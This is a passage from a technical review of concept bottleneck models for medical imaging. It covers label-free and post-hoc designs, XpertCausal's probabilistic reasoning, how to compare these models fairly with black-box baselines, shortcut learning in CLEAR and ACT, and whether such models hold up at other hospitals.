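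Joint training can also use images that have a diagnosis but no concept labels. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, tried this on masses and calcium deposits in mammograms and on lung nodules in CT scans. They applied the usual concept loss to images with concept labels. For the others, they used a looser loss that compares the model's average score for a concept with how often that concept occurs in patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have air bronchograms, but the model's scores for air bronchograms average only 0.3 across the pneumonia patients without concept labels in a training batch. The loss then pushes those scores up, without specifying which patients should get the higher ones.

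Ma and Gilhuijs also gave the label predictor sensible starting weights instead of random ones. The starting weight for a concept is

w = logit P(disease | concept present) − logit P(disease | concept absent),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 70% of patients with consolidation have pneumonia, and 24% of those without it do, then w = 0.85 − (−1.15) = 2.0, the weight in the table above.

When 10% of patients had concept labels, the average AUROC for the concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for masses, from 0.65 to 0.79 for calcium deposits and from 0.60 to 0.64 for nodules. Most of the gain in the mammograms came from the starting weights, but the percentages behind those weights came from the concept labels of all the training patients, so the method used labels from more than 10% of them. Rougher percentages based on general radiology knowledge also helped. Averaged over tests with 0% to 20%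 of patients labelled, they gave an AUROC of 0.68 for masses, compared with 0.72 for the measured percentages and 0.59 for an ordinary CBM. Some scores may have improved only by tracking cancer itself, which often goes with an irregular margin, and the study's averages over all concepts can't rule this out.

### Early designs without hand-labelled images

Three designs from 2022 and 2023 need no concept labels on the images that the model learns to diagnose. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained black-box model into a concept bottleneck model. They freeze its image encoder and, for each concept, collect about 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't. These images can come from a different dataset. They train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of the two groups, and use the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the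 concept vector v. An image with embedding e gets the concept score (e · v) / (v · v).

For e = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the score is 24/25 = 0.96. If e doubles to (6, 8), the score doubles to 1.92, but the cosine similarity stays at 0.96. The scores are not probabilities, so 1.92 doesn't mean that the concept is certain to be present. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then predicts the diagnosis.

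For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts from a separate image collection, including "blue-whitish veil", a possible sign of melanoma. When a concept has no labelled examples, the text encoder of a vision-language model such as CLIP can turn its name into a vector, but they considered CLIP unreliable for specialised terms like "blue-whitish veil". They also offer a variant that uses the image embedding directly, alongside the concepts, to predict the diagnosis.

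*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* also starts from a frozen encoder, but CLIP supplies the concept labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-3 proposes concepts. Filters then remove any that are longer than 30 characters, nearly the same as a class name or another concept, or a poor match for every training image.
2. CLIP calculates the similarity between every training image and every remaining phrase.
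3. For each concept, training finds a direction in the encoder's embedding along which the images' scores rise and fall as CLIP's similarities do. To emphasise clear examples, the program standardises both sets of numbers and cubes them before comparing them. An image three standard deviations above average gets a value of 27, while one that is one standard deviation above gets 1. Concepts that match CLIP too poorly on new images drop out.
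4. A sparse linear layer learns the diagnosis, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The third design, described by Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) in *Language in a Bottle*, uses the similarity between image and phrase as the concept score instead of training a concept predictor. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a selection procedure favours phrases that match few classes and differ from each other. Only the linear layer needs training. The weight linking a phrase to a class starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase about that class. A normalising step keeps every weight positive, so no finding can count against a diagnosis the way an enlarged heart, with a weight of −0.6, counted against pneumonia earlier.

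Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied concepts written in ordinary language to medical images, partly to prevent shortcuts. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) gives the example of a black-box model that might diagnose Covid-19 in a healthy person because they are old. The survey adds that these bottlenecks need a strong medical vision-language model. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023) selects only the generated concepts that are visually relevant.

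Training the last layer can't make up for a weak vision-language model. *AdaCBM* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues) explains this geometrically. Each concept phrase defines a direction, and an image's similarity to the phrase is its position along that direction. The last layer can stretch or shift these positions, but it can't correct an image that is in the wrong place. *AdaCBM* therefore adds a small trainable network between the image encoder and the bottleneck, which made the diagnoses more accurate. But this network learns only from the diagnoses, so it may move an image towards "consolidation" because the patient has pneumonia, even if the X-ray shows no consolidation.

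### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems replace general tools with medical ones. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) followed the label-free recipe on a chest X-ray dataset. GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and CXR-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on medical images, scored how well each image matched each concept. A clustering program then split each concept's scores into a high group and a low group, which became the yes and no labels. Clustering always returns two groups, even when no image shows the concept, so the recipe first discards concepts that match no training image well.

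Medical vision-language models can still fail on fine detail. Ma and Gilhuijs tested Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on mammograms and their reports, and CT-CLIP, its counterpart for chest CT. In predicting properties of single tumours, such as shape and margin, both had an average AUROC of around 0.50, no better than guessing.

A model of this kind can diagnose accurately even if its concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On everyday photographs, accuracy approached that of the black box as they added more random vectors, and models with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so the label predictor can reconstruct the embedding from enough different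 scores, just as two equations determine two unknowns, regardless of what the concepts are called.

To expose this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used computer-drawn shapes with known colours and textures. They compared each model's own label predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for combining true concepts. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the fixed predictor should work as well as the model's own.

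| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy with the model's own label predictor | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, true labels on the same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| Post-hoc, true labels on a very different kind of image | 100% | 21% |
| Label-free, similarities from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 100% | 4% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |

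Guessing would be right 3% of the time. The object detector had learned from natural photographs, so drawn shapes were an unusually hard test for it. The last row shows that random errors can largely cancel out in training, while consistent ones don't. In chest X-rays, a vision-language model would make a consistent error if it gave "air bronchogram" a high score whenever it detected consolidation. Random errors can also do harm, and Park and colleagues found that they did considerable damage on bird photographs.

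Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require concept labels for the target images. The developer trains a simple classifier to distinguish embeddings of the borrowed concept images from embeddings of the images to be diagnosed. If the classifier separates them easily, the concept vectors probably won't transfer. On the drawn shapes, this measure correlated with the actual errors in the concept scores at above 0.9.

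*Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts and names patterns in the encoder's own embeddings, as De Santis and colleagues do, so it doesn't use borrowed images. The system then approximates each image's embedding with a few of these patterns, and a linear layer predicts from the approximation.

### From diseases to findings: XpertCausal

The label predictors described so far all predict the diagnosis from the findings, but diseases cause the findings. XpertCausal, which Rafferty and colleagues published in May 2026, models how diseases produce findings, then works backwards to calculate the diagnosis. It is still a strict CBM with an ordinary concept predictor.

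A radiologist first rated how strongly each of 11 concepts is linked to each of six labels:

| Concept | No relevant finding | Suspected cancer | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion | Heart failure | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | strong | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mass | – | strong | – | weak | – | – |
| Nodular disease | – | strong | weak | – | – | – |
| Irregular hilum/mediastinum | – | strong | – | – | weak | – |
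| Pneumonitis | – | – | strong | – | – | – |
| Consolidation | – | – | strong | – | – | – |
| Opacities | – | weak | weak | – | weak | – |
| Infection | – | – | strong | – | – | – |
| Pleural disease | – | weak | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| Enlarged heart | – | – | – | – | strong | – |
| Absent lung markings | – | – | – | weak | – | strong |

Each link has a strength η between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the disease alone produces the finding. Each finding also has a leak, the probability that it appears without any of the listed diseases. The model combines them with a formula called noisy-OR:

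P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏(1 − η),

where the product runs over the diseases the patient has. The finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. Suppose opacities have a leak of 0.05 and strengths of 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.4 for heart failure. In a patient with both diseases, the probability of an opacity is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.715.

To get from findings back to diseases, XpertCausal uses Bayes' rule:

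P(diseases | findings) = P(findings | diseases) × P(diseases) / P(findings).

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over every possible combination of diseases. Suppose the X-ray shows an opacity, 20% of patients have pneumonia, 10% have heart failure, and the two occur independently:

| Diseases | Share of patients | Probability of an opacity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.050 | 0.0360 |
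| Pneumonia only | 0.18 | 0.525 | 0.0945 |
| Heart failure only | 0.08 | 0.430 | 0.0344 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.715 | 0.0143 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1792 |

The probability of pneumonia is (0.0945 + 0.0143) / 0.1792 = 61%, up from 20% before the X-ray. With five diseases there are only 32 combinations, so a computer can go through them all.

The radiologist's ratings set the initial strengths, and training then adjusts them, but a link that the radiologist left out stays at zero. After training, strong links averaged 0.73 and weak ones 0.10, so the strengths in the example are higher than the model would typically learn for opacities. Rafferty and colleagues also trained a version that could learn any link. It was less accurate, and it wrongly learned a link of 0.46 from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to "Unremarkable", the label for a normal X-ray.

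The shares of patients used in the calculation come from the training data, from which Rafferty and colleagues removed many healthy patients to balance the classes. A hospital would need to substitute its own shares, but this design would let it do so without retraining the concept predictor.

### How easily a person can follow each label predictor

A linear layer is the easiest to check by hand, because it only multiplies each finding's score by a weight and adds the results. Developers can also edit the weights. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* reports changing ten weights by hand in a model for everyday photographs, which corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. However, a given score always adds the same amount to the sum, whatever the other findings are, so a linear layer can't express a rule such as "an effusion suggests heart failure only if the heart is also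 enlarged".

A decision tree can express that rule. It applies a series of tests, such as whether the enlarged heart score is above 0.5, and a doctor can follow the path to the answer. The drawback is that this test sends scores of 0.49 and 0.51 down different branches but 0.51 and 0.99 down the same one.

A decision tree's path to a diagnosis is useful only if the doctor can see it. XpertXAI uses a decision tree, but its explanation lists the two concepts with the highest scores, whether or not they affected the diagnosis. XpertCausal ranks concepts by how much more likely they are with the predicted disease than without it. For an X-ray whose report mentioned a "hilar mass" (a mass where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung), XpertXAI listed "Mass" and "Opacities", while XpertCausal listed "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", which matched the report.

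A radiologist can easily judge the structure of a probabilistic graph like XpertCausal by agreeing or disagreeing with each link. Individual predictions are harder to follow because evidence for one disease can lower the probability of another that would explain the same finding. Suppose the patient with the opacity also has an enlarged heart, a finding with a leak of 0.05 and a strength of 0.6 for heart failure. The probability of heart failure rises from 27% to 82%, and that of pneumonia falls from 61% to 37%, even though the table has no link between pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Doctors also reason this way, but few could check the arithmetic quickly.

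Reading the weights of some newer label predictors doesn't show how they reach a diagnosis. *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (Lin, Zhang and Lu, 2025) first trains concept scores to match image-to-phrase similarities. It then passes the concepts through a graph transformer, a large network that repeatedly mixes information between linked concepts and words. Another neural network makes the diagnosis. The concepts still have names, but to find out how much one matters, a doctor would have to change its score and see what happens to the diagnosis.

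## Measuring the cost in accuracy

Published comparisons of CBMs with black-box baselines range from a loss of 18.7 percentage points in accuracy, on bird photographs, to a gain of 0.11 in AUROC, on chest X-rays. Much of that range comes from how researchers chose the baseline and the labels, so a reported difference means little unless the reader knows both.

### What a fair comparison needs

With unlimited training data, a bottleneck could never make a network more accurate. The two halves of a CBM form a single network, f(g(x)), and a black box with the same encoder could in principle learn the same function or a better one. With limited data, a bottleneck can help by making the network less likely to learn accidental patterns. But a CBM can also score higher than a black box because it learned from extra labels, because the baseline was poorly tuned, or by chance.

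A developer who wants to measure the effect of the concept layer alone has to control several things:

- **Encoder.** Both models should start from the same pretrained encoder, and training should adjust it in both or in neither.
- **Data.** Both models need the same images and diagnoses. All images of one patient belong in the same part of the split, because two X-rays of the same person look alike.
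- **Labels.** The diagnosis should come from a separate source, such as a biopsy, since circular labels favour the CBM.
- **Tuning.** Developers choose settings such as the learning rate by trying several values on validation images. The baseline should get as many tries as the CBM.
- **Chance.** Both models need several training runs, and the results should include the spread.
- **Hospital.** At least one test set should come from a hospital that supplied no training images.

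Tuning can affect accuracy more than the concept layer does. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, built classifiers on five pretrained encoders in two ways, by training a linear layer on top of the frozen encoder and by adjusting the whole network. With the encoder PMC-CLIP on a set of Vietnamese chest X-rays, the linear layer reached an AUROC of 0.777, but adjusting the whole network gave only 0.580. The fully adjusted network could have matched the linear layer, so its training probably went wrong. A CBM with an AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.12 above the fully adjusted baseline but 0.08 below the linear one.

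A consistent gap between two models can look uncertain if a paper reports only the spread of each model's results. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into five groups and train five times, each time testing on a different group. Suppose a baseline's AUROCs in the five tests are 0.920, 0.930, 0.935, 0.940 and 0.950, and the CBM's are 0.902, 0.914, 0.917, 0.924 and 0.933. The CBM is worse in every test, by between 0.016 and 0.018. But the averages are 0.935 and 0.918, and each model's results have a standard deviation of about 0.011, which makes the gap of 0.017 look uncertain. The results vary this much because the groups differ in difficulty, which affects both models equally. Papers should therefore report the spread of the differences, but most report only the spread of each model's results.

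With a single test set, a developer can use the bootstrap. A program draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It subtracts the CBM's AUROC on this sample from the other model's, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences lie between 0.004 and 0.030, the CBM is very probably less accurate on patients like these. Measuring variation between training runs still requires retraining the models.

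A third model worth training predicts the concepts and the diagnosis in parallel from one embedding. This multitask model learns from the same labels as the CBM but has no bottleneck, so if it beats the plain baseline by as much as the CBM does, the gain came from the extra labels.

Testing a model at a second hospital shows whether it relies on patterns specific to the first. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites pneumonia classifiers that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. It also cites a hip fracture model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers matched patients on personal characteristics and hospital procedures. If a black-box model uses such shortcuts and a CBM can't, a test at the original hospital will overstate how much accuracy the CBM loses.

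### The closest match: one encoder with and without a bottleneck

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this standard. Harmanani, Long and colleagues trained the same encoder, a large version of CLIP, to distinguish malignant from benign breast lesions, first directly and then through a layer of concepts. Their ultrasound set has 1,875 images from 1,064 patients. The diagnoses came from biopsies, and the labels for 15 BI-RADS concepts, such as "spiculated margin", came from a radiologist. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept each patient's images in the same fold.

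The table gives their AUROCs with standard deviations, along with results for other CBM designs on the same images.

| Model | Breast ultrasound | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder, no concepts | 0.935 ± 0.012 | 0.824 ± 0.025 |
| Same encoder with a bottleneck | 0.918 ± 0.009 | 0.818 ± 0.010 |
| AdaCBM | 0.879 ± 0.005 | 0.756 ± 0.030 |
| Original CBM design | 0.848 ± 0.023 | 0.796 ± 0.013 |
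| Post-hoc CBM | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.727 ± 0.000 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.600 ± 0.028 | 0.700 ± 0.004 |

On ultrasound, the bottleneck lowered the AUC by 0.017. Given 1,000 pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion, the CBM would rank about 17 fewer pairs correctly. This loss is probably real but small. On mammograms, the bottleneck lowered the AUC by 0.006, well within the spread, and balanced accuracy was slightly higher with it (75.8% compared with 75.5%). The researchers cropped every image to the lesion, which removed surroundings that a black box might have used but a list of lesion properties couldn't describe. The loss could be larger on whole images.

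On the bird photographs in CUB, the same change reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the task has 200 possible answers instead of two. A slightly wrong score is much more likely to make a model confuse two species of sparrow than mistake a benign lesion for a malignant one. For a system that must choose between dozens of diseases, the drop will probably be closer to the one for birds than to the one for breast lesions.

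The source of the concepts mattered far more than the bottleneck. The label-free CBM, which doesn't use the radiologist's labels, reached only 0.600 on ultrasound. A weaker encoder can't explain most of that gap, because the weakest one Harmanani and colleagues tested still reached 0.874 without concepts. General vision-language models have had little exposure to ultrasound, so they detect features such as a shadow behind a lesion poorly.

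The table also shows that mismatched encoders distort the measured loss in accuracy. Comparing the original CBM design with the large CLIP encoder would give a loss of 0.087 on ultrasound, five times the loss with matched encoders.

Harmanani and colleagues' own system, MedCBR, has the highest AUROCs in the study, 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. But it predicts the diagnosis directly from the image embedding, alongside the concepts, so these figures don't show that a bottleneck preserves accuracy. The ablation, in which the researchers added or removed one component at a time, is more informative. They had a vision-language model write a short report on each training image, based on the concept labels, the diagnosis and the BI-RADS guideline, and trained the encoder to match images with reports. This training raised the strict bottleneck version to 0.920 on ultrasound, 0.831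 on mammograms and 72.9% on birds. The mammography figure is above the plain encoder's 0.824, but the plain encoder was not trained on reports.

All of these tests used images from the same collections as the training data, so they can't show how the loss in accuracy from using a concept bottleneck would change at another hospital.

### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that a CBM could be more accurate than its baseline. Their models predicted the severity of knee arthritis on a standard scale. The typical error was 0.418 grades for CBMs trained sequentially or jointly and 0.441 for a network with the same encoder but no concept labels. The spread between runs was under 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their multitask model had an error of 0.425, so most of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from forcing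 the diagnosis through them.

The knee task also suited concept models, because doctors assign the arthritis grade by looking for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and both were among the ten concepts. A model that scores them correctly has almost all it needs for the grade. Bird identification is a harder test, because ornithologists don't define species by the 112 yes-or-no attributes used as concepts. The baseline misidentified 17.5% of the bird photographs, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the sequential and independent CBMs about 24%. The joint model lost little accuracy, but it used a low concept weight (λ = 0.01), which leaves room for leakage.

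In *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Brocki and Chung (2023) reported nearly equal accuracy on lung nodules for their system, ConRad (89.7%), and an end-to-end network with the same encoder design, ResNet-50 (89.1%). The difference is about five of the 854 nodules, and the random error on each figure is around one percentage point.

Even this tie is hard to interpret as a result about CBMs. ConRad combines eight predicted concepts, such as spiculation and diameter, with 107 measurements of the nodule's brightness, shape and texture. A program calculates these measurements inside an outline that radiologists drew, and the baseline had no such outline. Brocki and Chung also tried five label predictors and reported the best result. They had chosen some settings using the whole dataset, including the nodules they later used for testing.

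Another problem is that Brocki and Chung took the diagnoses from radiologists' ratings of how suspicious each nodule looked, leaving out nodules with a median rating of "ambiguous". The same radiologists had rated the eight concepts. A radiologist who notices spiculation will usually rate the nodule as suspicious, so the concepts predict the rating better than they would predict a biopsy result.

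XpertCausal, the chest X-ray model that works backwards from diseases to findings, has the largest reported gain. Rafferty and colleagues compared it with an end-to-end version of its encoder, InceptionV3, on the same images:

| Model | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 |
| Same design, links learned freely | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| XpertXAI, with a decision tree | 0.736 | 0.680 |
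| InceptionV3, no concepts | 0.683 | 0.612 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The first three models use the same concept scores, so the differences between their results come from the label predictor alone. The decision tree's AUROC is low partly because the tree gives every patient who reaches the same branch the same probability, so it can't rank those patients against one another.

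A gain of 0.114 over the end-to-end network is too large to credit to the bottleneck without further evidence. The end-to-end network's AUROC of 0.683 looks low for chest X-rays. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on CheXpert, and all reached at least 0.875, although CheXpert has different images and labels. The concept predictor also learned from 11 concept labels per image that the end-to-end network never received. Most importantly, the concepts and the diagnoses come from the same reports, which may account for part of the gain. Rafferty and colleagues report one figure per model, with no measure of spread, and all the images come from a single hospital's archive. A multitask baseline and a test set with independently confirmed diagnoses would show how much of the gain remains.

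### ConceptCLIP

A better source of concept scores could reduce the loss of accuracy without extra labelling. Nie and colleagues built ConceptCLIP for this purpose, using 23 million captioned images from medical articles. A program found the medical terms in each caption and linked them to a standard dictionary, so that different names for the same finding counted as one concept. Training brought each image's embedding closer to that of its caption and matched each concept to the region of the image that fitted it best. This matching is meant to make the model associate "pleural effusion" with the base of the lung rather than the whole X-ray.

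Nie and colleagues built a CBM from ConceptCLIP, a medical vision-language model, by scoring each image on a list of concepts and training a linear layer on the scores. They built CBMs from other medical vision-language models in the same way and compared all the CBMs with fully fine-tuned black boxes. The black boxes consistently beat the CBMs built on the other models. ConceptCLIP's CBM had an AUROC 0.061 higher than the next-best CBM. In their 2025 preprint, they wrote that it matched or beat the black boxes "in most settings", with a 5.58% advantage on LUNA16, a set of lung nodule scans.

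The version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* covers 78 datasets and makes a weaker claim. According to SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026), the CBM matches or exceeds fine-tuned black boxes "in some settings". The black boxes may not always have been strong baselines, since full fine-tuning sometimes did worse than a linear layer in the same project. On one pneumonia dataset, for example, ConceptCLIP reached 0.875 with a frozen encoder and a linear layer, but 0.862 after fine-tuning. The comparison between CBMs is more reliable, and it suggests that when a vision-language model supplies the concept scores, much of the accuracy loss comes from the model recognising the concepts poorly.

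### CLEAR: 368,294 observations

CLEAR, which Tianyu Han and colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, replaces the short list of concepts with a very long one. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the conclusions of old radiology reports into short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart). Removing duplicates leaves 368,294.
2. An image encoder and a text encoder learn to give an X-ray and its report similar embeddings. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *CLEAR*, they trained on 873,342 pairs from 239,091 patients.
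3. For a new X-ray, the image encoder produces an embedding of 768 numbers. Its cosine similarity with each observation gives 368,294 concept scores.
4. A second language model has already turned each observation into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. CLEAR multiplies each of these lists by the observation's score and adds the results, which gives a single list of 4,096 numbers for the X-ray.
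5. A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from that list. Alternatively, CLEAR can compare the list with the phrases "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", which requires no diagnostic training. Developers call this zero-shot classification.

To find which observations matter for a diagnosis, a program multiplies each observation's 4,096 numbers by the linear layer's weights and adds the products. The observations with the highest totals raise the prediction most.

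The supplement to *CLEAR* compares its linear classifier with one built on CheXzero, an earlier chest X-ray model without a concept layer. Both classifiers learned the diagnoses from Boston X-rays and were tested on 500 X-rays from Stanford. CLEAR had the higher AUROC for nine of 13 labels and CheXzero for three, with averages of 0.870 for CLEAR and 0.833 for CheXzero. The gap was widest for pneumothorax, at 0.894 and 0.679. The comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because the two models also have different encoders and training data. CLEAR's encoder had also trained on 223,228 images from Stanford, though none from the 500 test patients.

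The matched baseline for CLEAR would be a linear layer on the 768-number image embedding. The two would probably perform almost equally, because CLEAR has so many concepts that its concept layer hardly restricts the information that reaches the diagnosis. Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concept vectors preserved accuracy for the same reason. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the concepts are sufficient.

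Han and colleagues also used CLEAR to build a stricter CBM from a much smaller selection of observations. On test sets from four institutions, the stricter model's expected calibration error was between 0.007 and 0.040, lower than a standard CBM's on every set. The largest improvement was on Spanish X-rays, from 0.052 to 0.025. Some of the selected observations, such as "Left apical pneumothorax resolved" and "Severe pulmonary edema worsened", still can't be checked against a single image.

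### The confounder that CLEAR exposed

One of CLEAR's 13 labels is an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest that holds the heart and major blood vessels. CheXzero reached an AUROC of 0.896 for this label in zero-shot classification. Training on the Boston diagnoses lowered its AUROC to 0.728, and CLEAR's trained classifier reached 0.727.

CLEAR's list of influential observations suggested why. Most of the top ones described atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which often accompanied an enlarged cardiomediastinum in the Boston data. The classifier had learned to treat atelectasis as a sign of the enlargement. Han and colleagues then kept only the 49,167 observations about the centre of the chest and retrained the linear layer, leaving the encoder unchanged. The AUROC rose to 0.784, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over 20 runs.

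This is a practical advantage over CheXzero, whose embedding did not show the cause at all. But the correction recovered only about a third of the 0.17 that CheXzero had lost, and a zero-shot black box still scored far higher. It is also a single example, tested on the same X-rays on which the fault had appeared. Removing the other observations discouraged the shortcut but did not make it impossible, because the remaining 49,167 scores could in principle still be combined to reconstruct the whole embedding, including any signs of atelectasis.

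Han and colleagues added this experiment after a reviewer called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable", according to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. The reviewer also considered the work an incremental step beyond CheXzero and raised three further objections.

The reviewer argued that reports can contain shortcuts, so a radiologist would still have to judge whether each concept was a real finding or an artefact. In response, three radiologists rated the ten most influential observations for each of the 13 labels. They judged 89.8% relevant to the diagnosis, 10.2% genuine but non-specific, and none to be artefacts. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, 80% were non-specific, which fits the atelectasis problem. The radiologists judged only whether a phrase suited a disease, so their ratings don't establish whether the X-rays with high scores showed the finding.

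The reviewer also asked for evidence that the language model had extracted the observations correctly. The three radiologists compared 50 observations with the original reports, rated 97.3% as faithful and found nothing invented. A sample of 50 from 368,294 observations is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

The reviewer's last objection was to the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations". A high similarity between an image and a phrase is a statistical association and doesn't establish that the finding is in the image. Han and colleagues agreed and changed the wording to say that predictions are "decomposable into weighted contributions". The reviewer recommended no further changes but still thought the method was close to earlier work.

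### Do bottlenecks hold up better at other hospitals?

Some researchers accept that a CBM may be less accurate than a black box on data from the hospital where it was trained, but expect it to do better elsewhere. A list of lung findings doesn't include the scanner's make or the font of the side marker, so a CBM should find it harder to use them. Testing this requires measuring both models at the training hospital and at another hospital. Suppose the black box has an AUROC of 0.90 at the training hospital and 0.80 at the other, while the CBM has 0.88 and 0.82. The CBM is 0.02 worse at the training hospital but 0.02 better at the other, so the claim holds. If the CBM had instead fallen to 0.78, it would be 0.02 worse at both hospitals, and the bottleneck would have given no protection.

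In an early test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified about 63% of the birds, compared with about half for the CBMs, because the CBMs depended less on the background.

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) applies concept bottleneck models to chest X-rays and skin lesions with a system called KnoBo. KnoBo draws its concepts from medical texts, trains a predictor for each one, and combines their outputs in a linear layer. An extra training term pulls the layer's weights towards known medical associations, so a finding that textbooks link to a disease should count towards that diagnosis. The study covers 20 datasets, half of them deliberately confounded. For example, the patient's sex might correlate with the diagnosis in training, with the correlation reversed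 in the test set. KnoBo beat fine-tuned black-box models on the confounded datasets by 32.4% on average.

A reversed test is much harsher than a move to a new hospital. A network that has learned to recognise sex instead of disease will be wrong about nearly every patient on such a test, while real hospitals differ in many small ways and seldom reverse a pattern completely. KnoBo's result is good evidence that textbook concepts can keep a model from relying on a strong shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a CBM would preserve when moved between two ordinary hospitals.

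Later results suggest that a concept layer alone does little to prevent a drop in performance on new data. CLEAR's classifier for enlarged cardiomediastinum, which used hundreds of thousands of named concepts, did as badly as CheXzero when it was moved from Boston data to Stanford data. It improved only after people removed the irrelevant concepts. Ali and colleagues trained their lung nodule network on eight radiological concepts and then tested it, unchanged, on a second collection of scans. Its AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.787, and its accuracy from 87.3% to 80.4%. Their network also passes image features directly to the diagnosis, so the drop isn't evidence against strict CBMs, but it does show that learning concepts doesn't guarantee stable performance.

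Wu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on choosing concepts. Their system, ACT, applies CLEAR's approach to CT scans, with 376,194 observations. It isn't a strict CBM, for the same reason that CLEAR's main classifier isn't a narrow one. They trained linear classifiers to predict 221 conditions recorded in patients' health records, using a type of chest scan that the encoder had not trained on. ACT achieved an average AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, another vision-language model.

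The observations behind these predictions were often irrelevant. Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 conditions. A phrase about calcium in the aorta and the heart's arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Such calcium builds up with age, so the classifiers were probably estimating the patient's age. Wu and colleagues then restricted the classifiers for 86 conditions to observations that clinicians had specified as evidence. The average AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it.

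Removing the irrelevant observations therefore did not reduce accuracy, even on patients from the same collection, where the shortcut still worked. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to cut a long list down to concepts a doctor would accept. Finding out whether the shorter list also transfers better requires the same four results as before.

### The matched comparisons

In each row below, the baseline and the CBM use the same encoder design. The medical rows run roughly from the fairest comparison to the least fair, and the bird comparison comes last.

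| Study | Task and measure | Encoder | Baseline | CBM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmanani and colleagues | Breast ultrasound, AUROC | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.935 | 0.918 | CBM worse by 0.017 |
| Harmanani and colleagues | Mammography, AUROC | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.824 | 0.818 | CBM worse by 0.006 |
| Koh and colleagues | Knee arthritis, error in grades | ResNet-18 | 0.441 | 0.418 | CBM better by 0.023 |
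| Brocki and Chung | Lung nodules, accuracy | ResNet-50 | 89.1% | 89.7% (with added measurements) | CBM better by 0.6 points |
| Rafferty and colleagues | Chest X-rays, AUROC | InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.797 | CBM better by 0.114 |
| Koh and colleagues | Birds, accuracy | InceptionV3 | 82.5% | 80.1% (joint training) | CBM worse by 2.4 points |
| Harmanani and colleagues | Birds, accuracy | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.7% | 67.0% | CBM worse by 18.7 points |

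## Winning the accuracy back, and what is given up for it

A developer whose CBM is less accurate than its black-box baseline can try several remedies. Some still route every diagnosis through the named concepts. Others let information from the image reach the diagnosis without passing through those concepts, so the findings the doctor sees explain only part of the result, or none of it.

### More concepts per decision

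The simplest way to recover accuracy is to let the label predictor use more concepts for each diagnosis. De Santis and colleagues measure how many it uses with a metric called the number of contributing concepts. For each image and each possible diagnosis, they find the smallest number of concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, make up 95% of the total, and then average these counts.

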